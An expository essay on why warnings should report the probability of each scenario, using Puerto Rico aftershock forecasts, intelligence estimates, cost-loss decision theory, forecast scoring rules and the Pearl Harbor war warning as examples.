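# Why warnings should report the probability of each scenario and not only the most likely hypothesis

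## What a warning reports and what it can leave out

A warning is a message that lets somebody act before harm arrives. Weather services, seismologists, famine monitors and intelligence agencies all issue warnings, as bulletins, maps, briefings and memoranda. Forecasters and analysts rarely know what will happen. They can name the outcome they think most likely, or they can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. The argument for listing them is that an unlikely outcome may do so much harm that it should decide which precautions people take, and readers can't weigh an outcome that the warning omits. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) makes this argument for intelligence warnings.

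On January 7, 2020, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southwestern Puerto Rico. Five days later, the US Geological Survey (USGS) published a forecast for the month ahead. *Update for Puerto Rico* (2020) gave a 76% chance that aftershocks would continue to become less frequent and that none would reach magnitude 6. It gave a 21% chance of a second earthquake about as large as the first, and a 3% chance of one of magnitude 7.0 or more, which would have "serious impacts on communities nearby" and start its own aftershock sequence. A warning that reported only the most likely outcome would have described that outcome fairly but left out the other two.

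The two versions rest on the same calculations, but someone deciding whether families may sleep in cracked houses would read them differently. The single sentence supports letting the families go home. The full forecast gives a nearly one in four chance of another earthquake about as strong as the one that cracked the walls, or stronger, including a small chance of one that releases at least eight times the energy.

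A scenario is one of the possible outcomes that a warning covers, and the most likely hypothesis is the scenario with the highest probability. That hypothesis can still be improbable. If four scenarios have probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 15%, the most likely one has a 60% chance of being wrong. A probability distribution is a list of scenarios that covers everything that might happen, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Because the total is fixed, raising the probability of one scenario means lowering that of at least one other. USGS's *Evening Update for Puerto Rico* (2020), issued a day later, put the probability of the quiet month at 81%, which left 19% for the two damaging scenarios together, down from 24%.

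A list of scenarios for a political crisis needs a catch-all entry for "something not listed here", with its own probability, because crises can't be divided into a few ranges that cover every case, the way earthquakes can be grouped by size. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examines declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments that draw on reporting from across the US intelligence agencies. In one of its examples, from 1975, analysts left the catch-all implicit. They saw a "better-than-even chance" that a partial easing of US sanctions would bring Fidel Castro to serious negotiations. Everything else Castro might have done could together have had a probability close to 50%.

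The decision maker, whom intelligence writers often call the "principal", is the person who receives the warning and chooses the precaution. A false alarm is a warning or precaution that is not followed by a harmful event. A missed event is a harmful event that occurs without a timely warning, and Blum and Paté-Cornell include cases where the alert comes too late for the planned response. The lead time is the time between the warning and the event. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell measures the quality of a warning signal by its rates of false alarms and missed events. Anyone who acts on unlikely scenarios should expect many false alarms. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 3% probability occur about 3% of the time, so a decision maker who takes precautions against every 3% scenario will see nothing happen about 97 times in 100. Her policy can still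 be sensible if each precaution has a cost-loss ratio (its cost divided by the loss it would prevent) below 3%.

### The claim and the advice that goes with it

Blum and Paté-Cornell modeled the days before Pearl Harbor and concluded that warnings must cover the prospects of the different scenarios in a crisis and "not be restricted to the most likely hypothesis". Their reason is that decision makers act on the consequences of each outcome as well as its likelihood. A warning would still include the most likely hypothesis, and their conclusion does not tell anyone to prepare for the worst case.

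In *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, Paté-Cornell advises doctors, lawyers and engineers, as well as intelligence analysts, not to report the most likely hypothesis as if they were sure of it, especially when the alternatives include extreme outcomes. Her example is the set of tubes that US intelligence took for parts of Iraqi uranium centrifuges before the 2003 war. She grants that there was good reason to suspect a centrifuge program, but thinks the failure was giving too little attention to other possibilities that some people recognized at the time.

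She goes further and argues that a definite statement is defective even when it comes true. Someone who announces that a candidate will win leaves out how likely the win is, which the listener needs when making a decision. She also argues that unlikely scenarios can justify looking for more information as well as taking precautions. Doctors learn to consider common diagnoses before rare ones, but a rare diagnosis with extreme consequences is at least a reason to investigate further.

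Analysts have an incentive to leave out alternatives to the most likely hypothesis. Paté-Cornell mentions the pressure on them to "make the call", and Friedman and Zeckhauser show how a seemingly reasonable way of scoring forecasts adds to it. Suppose that in spring 2012 an analyst thought it 60% likely that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power in Syria through the year, and that her agency scored her by the probability she had put on whatever happened. If she reports a 60% chance that he stays and a 40% chance that he doesn't, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports a 100% chance that he stays, her expected score rises to 0.6, even though she has left out the 40% chance that he doesn't.

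A full list of scenarios can grow too long, because any scenario can be split by adding factors. Paté-Cornell advises analysts to present a few classes of scenarios, divided where the difference matters to the decision. An analysis of an oil spill, for example, needs the size of the hole in the tanker's hull but may not need its cause. She notes that analysts could see that the Arab world was unstable before 2010, but could not be expected to foresee that the death of a street vendor in Tunisia would start the uprisings.

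Detail can also mislead. It makes a scenario more vivid, so the scenario seems more likely, even though each added condition lowers its probability. If the 3% Puerto Rico scenario is split by hour of the day, each hour gets about an eighth of one percent, which looks safe to ignore. Splitting a scenario can also change which hypothesis is most likely. If the quiet month is split into four equally likely patterns of small aftershocks, at 19% each, the second large earthquake becomes the most likely hypothesis, although its probability is still 21%. The most likely hypothesis therefore depends partly on how forecasters divide the scenarios, and a reader who receives only that hypothesis cannot see how they did it.

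In Paté-Cornell's division of labor, the analyst describes what is known and what is not, and the principal, patient or client decides how much risk to accept. On this view, a surgeon who overstates the chances of success has made a decision that belonged to the patient. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, extends the analyst's duty to scientists, who should tell decision makers candidly what they do and do not know.

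In practice, the analyst can't leave all judgment of the outcomes to the decision maker. Someone must decide whether a faint signal is worth the decision maker's time, and that requires some view of how bad the outcomes would be. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore have the analyst use the decision maker's valuation of the outcomes and attitude to risk, not her own, when deciding whether to raise an alert. This relies on the large assumption that she knows those preferences.

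### Three separate claims

Advocates of probabilistic warning usually argue that a warning should name several scenarios, that it should attach a probability to each, and that the probability should be a number. In their sentence about the most likely hypothesis, Blum and Paté-Cornell explicitly ask only for more scenarios, though their model also produces numerical probabilities. Authors can easily do one of these things without the others. Of the 379 declassified estimates that Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed, 70 discussed a range of outcomes without indicating, even in words, how likely each was, and only 16 contained any numerical probability.

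It is also possible to give a probability without giving a number. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, tie seven verbal grades to bands of percentages. "Likely" stands for 55 to 80%, "unlikely" for 20 to 45% and "remote" for 1 to 5%. (The office revised the standards again in June 2023.) With that vocabulary, the Puerto Rico forecast could have taken any of four forms:

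| Content of the warning | Quiet month | Second earthquake of about magnitude 6.4 | Earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely hypothesis only | most likely | omitted | omitted |
| Several scenarios | possible | possible | possible |
| Scenarios with verbal probabilities | likely | unlikely | remote |
| Scenarios with numerical probabilities | 76% | 21% | 3% |

Each step down the table needs its own evidence. The case for naming more scenarios depends on whether knowing about the unlikely ones would change a decision maker's choice. Attaching probabilities is worthwhile only if they correspond to some degree with how often events happen, and scholars disagree about how well national security officials judge this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes one camp that finds these officials overconfident and another that finds them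 too timid because their profession discourages analytic risks. The case for using numbers depends on whether authors can tell a 3% chance from a 1% chance, and whether readers learn more from "3%" than from "remote".

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument for numbers is most persuasive where probabilities are small. "Remote", or even "less than five percent", could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and these odds call for different precautions when the possible loss is enormous. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues instead for less precision, saying that seven bands are already more exact than any forecast of human behavior can be and that four would be enough. The analyst also recalls writing or editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official scale, because analysts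 mostly write "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's memory, and it is better evidence of analysts' habits than of what they are able to judge.

### Probability and confidence

Some of the unease about exact figures comes from confusing probability with confidence. Probability is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence is how good the evidence behind that probability is, and so how much new information might change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with playing cards in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled pack is one in two, a diamond one in four, and an ace one in thirteen, and the evidence for all three figures is equally good. A 50% forecast for an election, by contrast, may come from a rigorous study of a tied race or from someone who has not looked into it.

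A government's decision can depend on how probable the most likely hypothesis is. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a Syrian site called al-Kibar was, of course, part of a weapons program. He added that he could offer the judgment only with low confidence, because he could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike the site.

A single vague word can obscure both the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in that estimate. In the 2012 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a 2007 US judgment that Iran was "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. A reader could take this to mean a 10% or a 40% chance, based on either reliable information or speculation. Each of these four combinations might support a different policy. ODNI's standards bar analysts from stating a confidence level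 and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Confidence in an estimate can mean the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable people might hold, or responsiveness, which is how much the estimate might shift as new information arrives. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) consider responsiveness the most useful of these because it helps a decision maker choose between acting now and waiting. In classical decision theory, a 3% estimate that is unlikely to change and one that could easily shift justify the same precaution if the decision maker must choose today. If she can wait, the less stable estimate gives her more reason to do so, as long as she would still have time to act.

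### Consequence neglect and probability neglect

How much a scenario matters depends on both its likelihood and the harm it would do, and people can neglect either one. Consequence neglect means attending to how likely scenarios are while ignoring how much harm each would do. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a large asteroid striking the earth, citing odds of between one in 50 million and one in 100 million in any year. These odds are so small that people may never consider the damage. Berger and colleagues suspect that this is why governments spend so little on the problem.

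Probability neglect is the opposite error, in which people focus on how bad a scenario would be and ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it, and argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that intense emotion fixes people's attention on the bad outcome rather than its likelihood. Berger and colleagues report an experiment in which Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students how much they would hypothetically pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students considered a risk of one in 100,000, others a risk of one in a million. When the researchers described the cancer plainly, students offered more to remove the larger risk. When the description was gruesome, they offered about the same for both, despite the tenfold difference in risk.

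A warning that gives only the most likely hypothesis invites consequence neglect, because the reader never sees the alternatives with serious consequences. Naming a frightening scenario without its probability invites probability neglect, as in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of the 2002 US estimate on Iraq. The estimate stated that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but gave no likelihood for that judgment. Its readers already knew how dangerous such weapons would be, but not how likely the judgment was to be true. A probability distribution is meant to guard against both errors, though on its own it doesn't describe consequences. USGS added a line about serious impacts to its least likely scenario. Without such a line, decision makers have to work out the consequences themselves.

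Critics raise three main objections to such distributions. The first is that recipients want a clear call, and under ODNI's own standards, analysts should put a clear main message up front. The second is that the numbers may be unreliable. *Assessment of the Aftershock Probability Estimates of the 2019–2020 Southwestern Puerto Rico Earthquake Sequence* reports that USGS gave a 1% chance of a larger earthquake after the magnitude 5.0 shock of January 6, 2020, and the magnitude 6.4 earthquake followed 22 hours later. The third is that a low number may reassure people who ought to act. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves warn that policymakers sometimes treat a small probability as zero.

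## Decision theory: when an unlikely scenario should change what is done

Whether a decision maker can safely treat a small probability as zero depends on how much a precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L from an event with probability p. Taking the precaution always costs C, while doing nothing costs an average of p × L over many similar occasions. The precaution is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $50,000 has a cost-loss ratio of 2%, so it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 2%.

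The rule comes from meteorology. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model behind it to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström. J. C. Thompson of the US Weather Bureau took it up in 1952, and again in 1955 with his colleague Glenn Brier. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, calls both papers landmarks. Allan Murphy, who then worked on the subject for decades, connected the rule to the scoring of forecasts in 1966. In 1977 he compared the value of long-run averages, yes-or-no forecasts and probabilities to someone who follows the rule.

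Cost-loss ratios differ widely between users. Richardson collects estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2 to 5% for orchards, 1 to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. If each of these users hears that the weather they fear has a 10% chance, the raisin grower and the orchardist should act, the road authority should not, and the airline's decision depends on the flight. A service that issues only yes-or-no warnings must pick one probability as the threshold for all of them. If it picks 4%, the road authority will grit far too often, and if it picks 12%, the orchardist will lose fruit.

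A forecaster who names only the likelier of two outcomes is using a probability threshold of 50%. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, points out that such a forecast in effect assigns every user a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. All of the ratios that Richardson lists are far lower.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) show in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* that naming the most likely outcome is the best policy in one situation, when every wrong prediction causes the same loss and every right one causes none. Flood warnings don't meet this condition, because a missed flood usually causes a greater loss than a false alarm, and the householder and the forecaster stand to lose different things. For warnings, Economou and colleagues recommend a general form of the cost-loss rule that handles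 any number of scenarios and precautions. The decision-maker multiplies each action's loss in each scenario by that scenario's probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

### A river town with three scenarios

A hypothetical town lies behind a river wall. The forecast gives an 80% chance of no flood, a 15% chance of minor flooding that would cost $2 million, and a 5% chance that the wall fails, which would cost $100 million. The town manager can lay sandbags for $0.2 million, which would prevent the loss from minor flooding but do nothing if the wall fails. Or she can move people and equipment to high ground for $3 million, which would also prevent the loss from minor flooding and would cut the loss from a wall failure to $10 million.

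If she does nothing, the expected cost is 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 100, or $5.3 million. With sandbags it is 0.2 + 0.05 × 100, or $5.2 million. The expected cost of moving is 3 + 0.05 × 10, or $3.5 million, so moving is the best choice.

The least likely scenario determines what the manager should do. If she hears only that the most likely outcome is no flood, she has no reason to spend anything. If the warning also gives the probability of a minor flood, she lays sandbags and saves $0.1 million on average. If it gives the probability of the wall failing as well, she moves everyone and saves a further $1.7 million.

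Now lower the chance of wall failure to 1% and raise the chance of no flood to 84%. The order changes:

| Action | Expected cost if wall failure has a 5% chance | Expected cost if wall failure has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $5.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Lay sandbags | $5.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Move people and equipment | $3.5 million | $3.1 million |

At 1%, laying sandbags is the better choice. But the everyday word "unlikely" describes the wall failure in both columns, and so does "remote" on the official US intelligence scale, which covers 1 to 5%. If the town receives the two forecasts equally often and every warning calls the wall failure "remote", the manager's best policy is to lay sandbags every time, at an average cost of $3.2 million. If the warnings give the probability instead, she can move people at 5% and lay sandbags at 1%, which lowers the average cost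 to $2.35 million, a saving of $0.85 million per warning.

If moving cost only $0.5 million, it would be the best choice at both 1% and 5%, so the manager would gain nothing by knowing which figure applied. A precise probability is therefore useful only if the threshold for some available precaution falls within the range that the vague word covers.

Few real services have such a clear table of losses. Economou and colleagues consider filling in the table the hardest and most important step, and they think an agency has a weak basis for its warnings if it can't quantify the losses and let outsiders examine them. They built a table for a typical member of the public and tested it on rainfall in the English county of Devon. Their system issued more high-level warnings than the tool that UK Met Office forecasters used as a first guess, and they suggest the tool may not suit people who are averse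 to risk.

### What a probability is worth compared with a single forecast

Thompson's 1972 study, which NASA paid for, includes a record that allows a direct comparison. It covers 915 forecasts of precipitation at Seattle, each made 36 hours ahead; precipitation fell on 309 of those occasions. Take a user who pays 1 unit for protection and loses 5 units if precipitation catches her unprotected, so that her ratio is 20%. From Thompson's counts one can work out what different policies would have cost her:

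| Policy | Times protected | Unprotected losses | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 915 | 0 | 915 |
| Protect when precipitation is the likelier outcome | 215 | 157 | 1,000 |
| Protect when its probability is 20% or more | 464 | 61 | 769 |
| Protect only when it will in fact fall (perfect forecast) | 309 | 0 | 309 |

The single-outcome forecast is worse for her than no forecast, because she would spend less by ignoring it and protecting every time. Using the probabilities, which came from the same forecasters and the same science, cuts her expense by almost a quarter compared with using the single-outcome forecast.

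Meteorologists turn such totals into a standard measure of value. They start with the cheaper of two fixed habits, always protecting or never protecting, and ask how much a forecast saves compared with that habit. They then divide by what a perfect forecast would save:

V = (expense of the best fixed habit − expense with the forecast) ÷ (expense of the best fixed habit − expense with perfect forecasts)

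A perfect forecast has a value of 1 and a useless one has a value of 0. For the Seattle user, acting on the more likely outcome has a value of −0.14 and acting on the probabilities has a value of 0.24.

Richardson calculated V for every possible ratio and plotted the results as a curve. He used forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. They predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 millimeter of precipitation would fall in a day at places in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. A single run of the model gave users with ratios near 0.3 about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it gave no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The center also ran an ensemble, which starts the model many times from slightly different conditions and uses the share of runs with rain as a probability. Every user did better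 with the ensemble than with the single run, and a much wider range of users got some benefit.

That result depends on each user choosing her own threshold. When Richardson imposed one threshold on everybody, much of the benefit disappeared. The advantage therefore comes less from the ensemble's extra computing than from leaving the yes-or-no decision to the person who knows the costs. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, reports a similar finding for the centers' own models. From three days ahead, the ensemble was worth more than a single forecast at higher resolution.

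Thompson had found that for users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios, adding probabilities to existing forecasts would save more than any conceivable advance in the science, but that the science mattered more for users near the middle of the range. From a survey of businesses, he estimated that the US economy could save $322 million a year through better use of forecasts and $417 million through more accurate ones. These sums rest partly on firms' guesses about their own losses, so their rough proportion is more informative than the dollar amounts. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, had also concluded that forecasters could make their work more valuable by communicating it differently, without becoming more skillful.

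Hydrologists took longer to adopt the idea. Krzysztofowicz (2001), in *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology*, observed that people had been making the argument for almost a century, yet most river forecasting systems still produced a single value and most researchers were still looking for the best estimate. He argued that probabilistic forecasts are scientifically more honest, permit flood warnings based on risk, make rational decisions possible, and bring further economic benefits.

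A river forecast shows why the second and third reasons matter. Suppose the best estimate is that the river will peak at 5.4 meters and the town's wall is 6 meters high. That estimate alone suggests that the town is safe, whether the chance of a peak above 6 meters is 1% or 20%. A distribution of possible peaks gives the probability of flooding for the town, and also for a farmer whose fields flood at 5 meters and a power station that floods at 7. Krzysztofowicz's *Bayesian Theory of Probabilistic River Forecasting* describes a method for producing such a distribution from any single-value model of a river basin, so a forecasting service could keep its existing model. Economou and colleagues identify him as the only author in their review who explicitly advocated using decision theory to issue flood warnings. Official thinking in the United States has since moved toward his view. NOAA (2025),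 the US agency responsible for weather and ocean forecasts, promotes ensemble forecasts of streamflow as a basis for "risk-based decisions" about floods, droughts and reservoirs.

These value figures assume that users know their own ratios and follow the rule. Whether people do so is a question for experiments.

### Partial protection, ruin and time

The simplest version of the rule assumes that a precaution prevents the whole loss. Richardson shows that the rule still holds when a precaution prevents only part of the loss, if L stands for that part. In the river town, moving costs $2.8 million more than sandbags and saves $90 million more if the wall fails. The threshold is 2.8 divided by 90, or about 3.1%, which is why the manager's decision changes between 1% and 5%.

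The rule also assumes that the decision maker cares only about her average cost over many occasions and can survive the losses along the way. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) gives the example of a New York retailer who must order winter coats before knowing how cold the winter will be. He can choose the order that maximizes his average profit, but one very warm winter early on could put him out of business before the good years arrive. He could give bankruptcy a heavy penalty in his calculation or buy insurance that pays out in a warm winter.

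The worse a loss would be, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act. Suppose the river town could not rebuild after a $100 million loss, and its council considers that outcome three times as bad as the money alone. At a 1% chance of wall failure, sandbags now have an expected cost equivalent to $3.2 million, while moving people still costs $3.1 million, so the council should move them at a probability that would not have justified it before. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way. Thompson made a similar adjustment for businesses with too little capital to absorb a run of losses. In his example for rain 36 hours ahead, a firm with a cost-loss ratio of 40% starts protecting itself at a forecast probability of 25%.

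A forecaster should also divide the scenarios finely enough to give a ruinous one its own probability, rather than include it in a broader category. The seasonal forecasts available to the coat retailer gave probabilities for a warm, a normal and a cool winter. Those categories covered every possibility, but the National Research Council notes that they gave no information about the extreme winter that would bankrupt him.

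Dividing a hazard into too many categories can make the danger look smaller than it is. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology examine the tables that many weather services use to combine severity and likelihood into a colored warning level. Suppose that a service warns when any category has a probability of at least 10%. One forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. Another gives moderate rain an 11% chance and the other two no chance. The second forecast triggers a yellow warning and the first triggers none, although the first is more dangerous, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke solve this by asking forecasters for the chances of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", so that a danger isn't missed because its probability is split among categories.

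The best choice also depends on whether the decision can wait, because forecasts improve but precautions take time. Suppose the river town's 5% reflects doubt among the forecasters, and tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to put the chance of wall failure at 9% or 1%. If the manager must decide today, the doubt makes no difference. The average is still 5%, and moving is best, at an expected cost of $3.5 million. If she could move tomorrow at the same cost, she should wait. She would then move if the forecast was 9%, at an expected cost of $3.9 million, and lay sandbags if it was 1%, at an expected cost of $1.2 million. The expected cost of waiting is the average of the two, $2.55 million.

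But a rushed move tomorrow may cost more and save less. If it would cost $5 million and leave $30 million exposed, the expected cost in the 9% case would be $7.7 million, and the average for waiting would rise to $4.45 million. The manager should then move today, even though the probability may well fall to 1% by morning. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report how far new information might shift an estimate because a manager who knows only the 5% can't tell whether waiting is worth anything.

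Warning services can make the warning level depend on lead time. Taggart and Wilke describe a set of tables in which the same severity and likelihood give a lower level several days ahead and a higher one as the hazard approaches. This suits precautions people can take quickly. But if an evacuation takes two days, a warning that reaches its top level six hours before the flood comes too late, and an early statement of the flood's probability, even a low one, is more useful.

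Warning at low probabilities can be counterproductive if people stop responding. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model compliance that depends on how sure the service is before it warns. They use the simplest assumption: a service that warns at 30% persuades 30% of people to act, and one that warns at 60% persuades 60%. When precautions cost little compared with losses, the ordinary rule would have the service warn at a very low probability. Under this assumption, the best threshold rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's severe weather service was using for its early warnings. The assumption is a guess about human behavior, but the result is still a serious argument against issuing a yes-or-no warning for every unlikely danger. It is a weaker argument against a warning that states a 5% probability, because such a warning doesn't tell everyone to act.

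### How scoring shapes what forecasters report

A forecaster's own incentives may not match those of the people she warns. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes and reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been right. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research center, lists the results of his 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times, was right 28 times, and missed 23 other tornadoes. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but a critic pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by saying "no tornado" every time. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) reports that three papers criticizing Finley's method or proposing better measures appeared within six months.

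The cost-loss rule can rank forecasts differently from the percentage correct. Someone who took precautions whenever Finley predicted a tornado would have paid for 100 precautions and suffered 23 unprotected losses. Someone who always relied on "no tornado" would have paid for no precautions and suffered 51 losses. Finley's forecasts were therefore worth more to anyone whose precaution cost less than 28% of the loss it prevented, even though a lower percentage of them were correct.

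Intelligence analysts face the same temptation when others judge them by a "batting average". The analyst who gave Assad a 60% chance of staying in power could expect a higher score by claiming certainty. The metaphor therefore adds to the pressure on analysts, although Friedman and Zeckhauser note that writers adopted it from baseball to relieve that pressure, since even good hitters fail most of the time. Judging analysts this way also gives them little reason to study unlikely events. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the summer of 2010, when few people would have predicted a substantial risk of uprisings across the Middle East, and an analyst who cared about her average could have ignored the possibility.

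The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, removes the reward for overstatement. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Syria analyst reports the 60% she believes, she scores 0.16 if Assad stays and 0.36 if he goes, so her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 100% instead, she scores 0 if he stays and 1 if he goes, which gives her a worse expected score of 0.40.

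This holds for every belief. A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p.

The same formula works poorly where warnings matter most, because it barely penalizes a forecaster for leaving out an unlikely scenario. A forecaster who believes that wall failure has a 5% chance and reports zero pays an expected penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. The Syria analyst's penalty for claiming certainty is 0.16, which is 64 times as large. Yet leaving out the wall failure costs the river town $1.7 million on average. A logarithmic score is harsher, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

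Richardson explains that the Brier skill score equals the total value of the forecasts to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real users seem to cluster at the low end, which accounts for the mismatch. The European center's ensemble had a Brier skill score of only 0.06 for rain of more than 20 millimeters in a day, which occurred on 2% of occasions. Yet the same forecasts gave users with the most suitable low ratios about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. An agency that looked only at the skill score might conclude that its heavy rain warnings were nearly worthless.

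Taggart and Wilke designed a family of scores for warning services. A forecaster can expect to score best by entering her honest probability for each level of severity. A service can choose how much weight to give each part of the table, but someone still has to decide how serious it is to miss an extreme event.

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) says a forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone decide. A warning that reports only the most likely hypothesis can have decent quality by some measures, as "no tornado" did, but lack consistency and, for many users, value.

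Forecasters should not inflate small probabilities to allow for the harm from missed events. Glahn sees "no excuse" for giving users biased probabilities. A user with a lot to lose can choose a low threshold for acting. If the forecaster has already turned 1% into 5% out of caution, the caution is counted twice, and the river town's manager will evacuate people when sandbags were the better choice.

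### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If unlikely scenarios can decide what people do, a sufficiently terrible scenario may seem to justify any precaution. The best-known political version of this reasoning is the "one percent doctrine". In Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name, Vice President Dick Cheney argues in November 2001 that if there is a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists are helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government must respond as if it were certain.

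Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% probability justifies spending up to 1% of the preventable loss, whereas the doctrine treats that probability as a certainty and so justifies spending up to all of it. In the river town, moving people instead of laying sandbags costs an extra $2.8 million and saves an extra $90 million if the wall fails. At a 1% probability of failure, that extra saving is worth $0.9 million on average, so a manager who followed the doctrine would move everyone and waste an average of $1.9 million each time. If a wall failure would cost $1 billion, she should move people at 1%, but she could reach that conclusion without treating the failure as certain.

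The stated probability limits how much it makes sense to spend on a precaution. At a probability of one in a million, preventing a $90 million loss is worth $90. If a warning describes the wall failure only as something the forecasters can't rule out, a frightened manager has no basis for limiting what she spends.

This reply works well when losses have a ceiling and somebody can estimate the probabilities. Philosophers have devised cases in which neither is true. In "Pascal's mugging", a variant of Pascal's argument for believing in God, a stranger threatens some astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that the threat is real, but he can always name a greater harm. If the probability you assign to the threat doesn't fall as fast as the harm grows, then under the rule you should eventually give him the wallet.

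A similar problem arises without a mugger when a distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as the losses grow. Suppose a flood has a one in two chance of costing $1 million, a one in four chance of costing $2 million, a one in eight chance of costing $4 million, and so on. Each possibility adds $0.5 million to the expected loss, and since the list never ends, the expected loss is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that uncertainty about catastrophic climate change could have this kind of effect on cost-benefit analysis.

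A town can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is limited. If a flood can destroy at most about $1 billion, the expected loss in this example is $6 million. Raising the limit a thousandfold, to about $1 trillion, raises the expected loss only to $11 million. But the limit would matter much more with a fatter tail, and nobody knows where to set it for a threat to a whole civilization, so the rule's answer would depend on the limit chosen.

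Very small probabilities are also hard to check. Forecasters can test a 5% estimate against a few hundred similar cases. But if they estimate one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in 1,000, they have a better than one in three chance of seeing no event in 1,000 forecasts, so they may never discover the error. That error changes the justified spending tenfold. A decision maker therefore can't rely on the product of p and L, and may have to choose precautions that are cheap or useful for other reasons.

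The harm a precaution might do is also not always known in advance. A military response to a possible nuclear program might start a war, so it too carries a small probability of an enormous loss. Cheney's doctrine can't settle such a case, because treating both dangers as certain gives a reason to attack and a reason not to. To compare the dangers, decision-makers need at least a rough probability for each.

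Weather services avoid the extremes by setting a minimum probability for warnings. In Taggart and Wilke's example, rain with less than a 10% chance never triggers a warning, however severe it would be. They want a minimum because severe weather always has some chance of occurring, so a service that warned about any chance at all would always have a warning in force. But a 10% minimum would also rule out a warning about the river town's wall, for which the right threshold is about 3%. Taggart and Wilke's framework allows a service to add a row to its warning table for probabilities from 3 to 10%, and to issue a warning in that row only when the danger is extreme.

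## A reconstructed crisis: Pearl Harbor in 1941

On December 7, 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and surprised its commanders. Blum and Paté-Cornell used the ten days before the attack to illustrate their case for probabilistic warnings. They modeled what an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division could have inferred during those days and when she should have raised an alert.

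### What the commanders were told

On November 27 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the Pacific and Asiatic fleets a message, telling them to consider it "a war warning". *The War Warning of November 27th*, from the Navy's Hewitt Inquiry into the disaster, reproduces it. Stark wrote that talks with Japan had ended and that he expected an aggressive move within days. He said Japanese troops and ships seemed to be preparing to land in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula (the narrow neck of land leading to Malaya) or possibly Borneo, but he did not mention Hawaii.

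Stark later testified that he had named the places where an attack was most likely. His office had agreed that an attack on Hawaii was possible, but he and his advisers generally did not expect one. Admiral Turner, who drafted the message, testified that he did expect some kind of attack on Hawaii but had listed only places where Japan might land troops. Both men were explaining themselves after the attack. Whichever account is right, Kimmel and the other recipients had no way of knowing that Washington had considered Hawaii and left it out.

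The list was incomplete, but the places it named were correct. Japan attacked the Philippines and the Malay Peninsula on the first day of the war, and Borneo about a week later.

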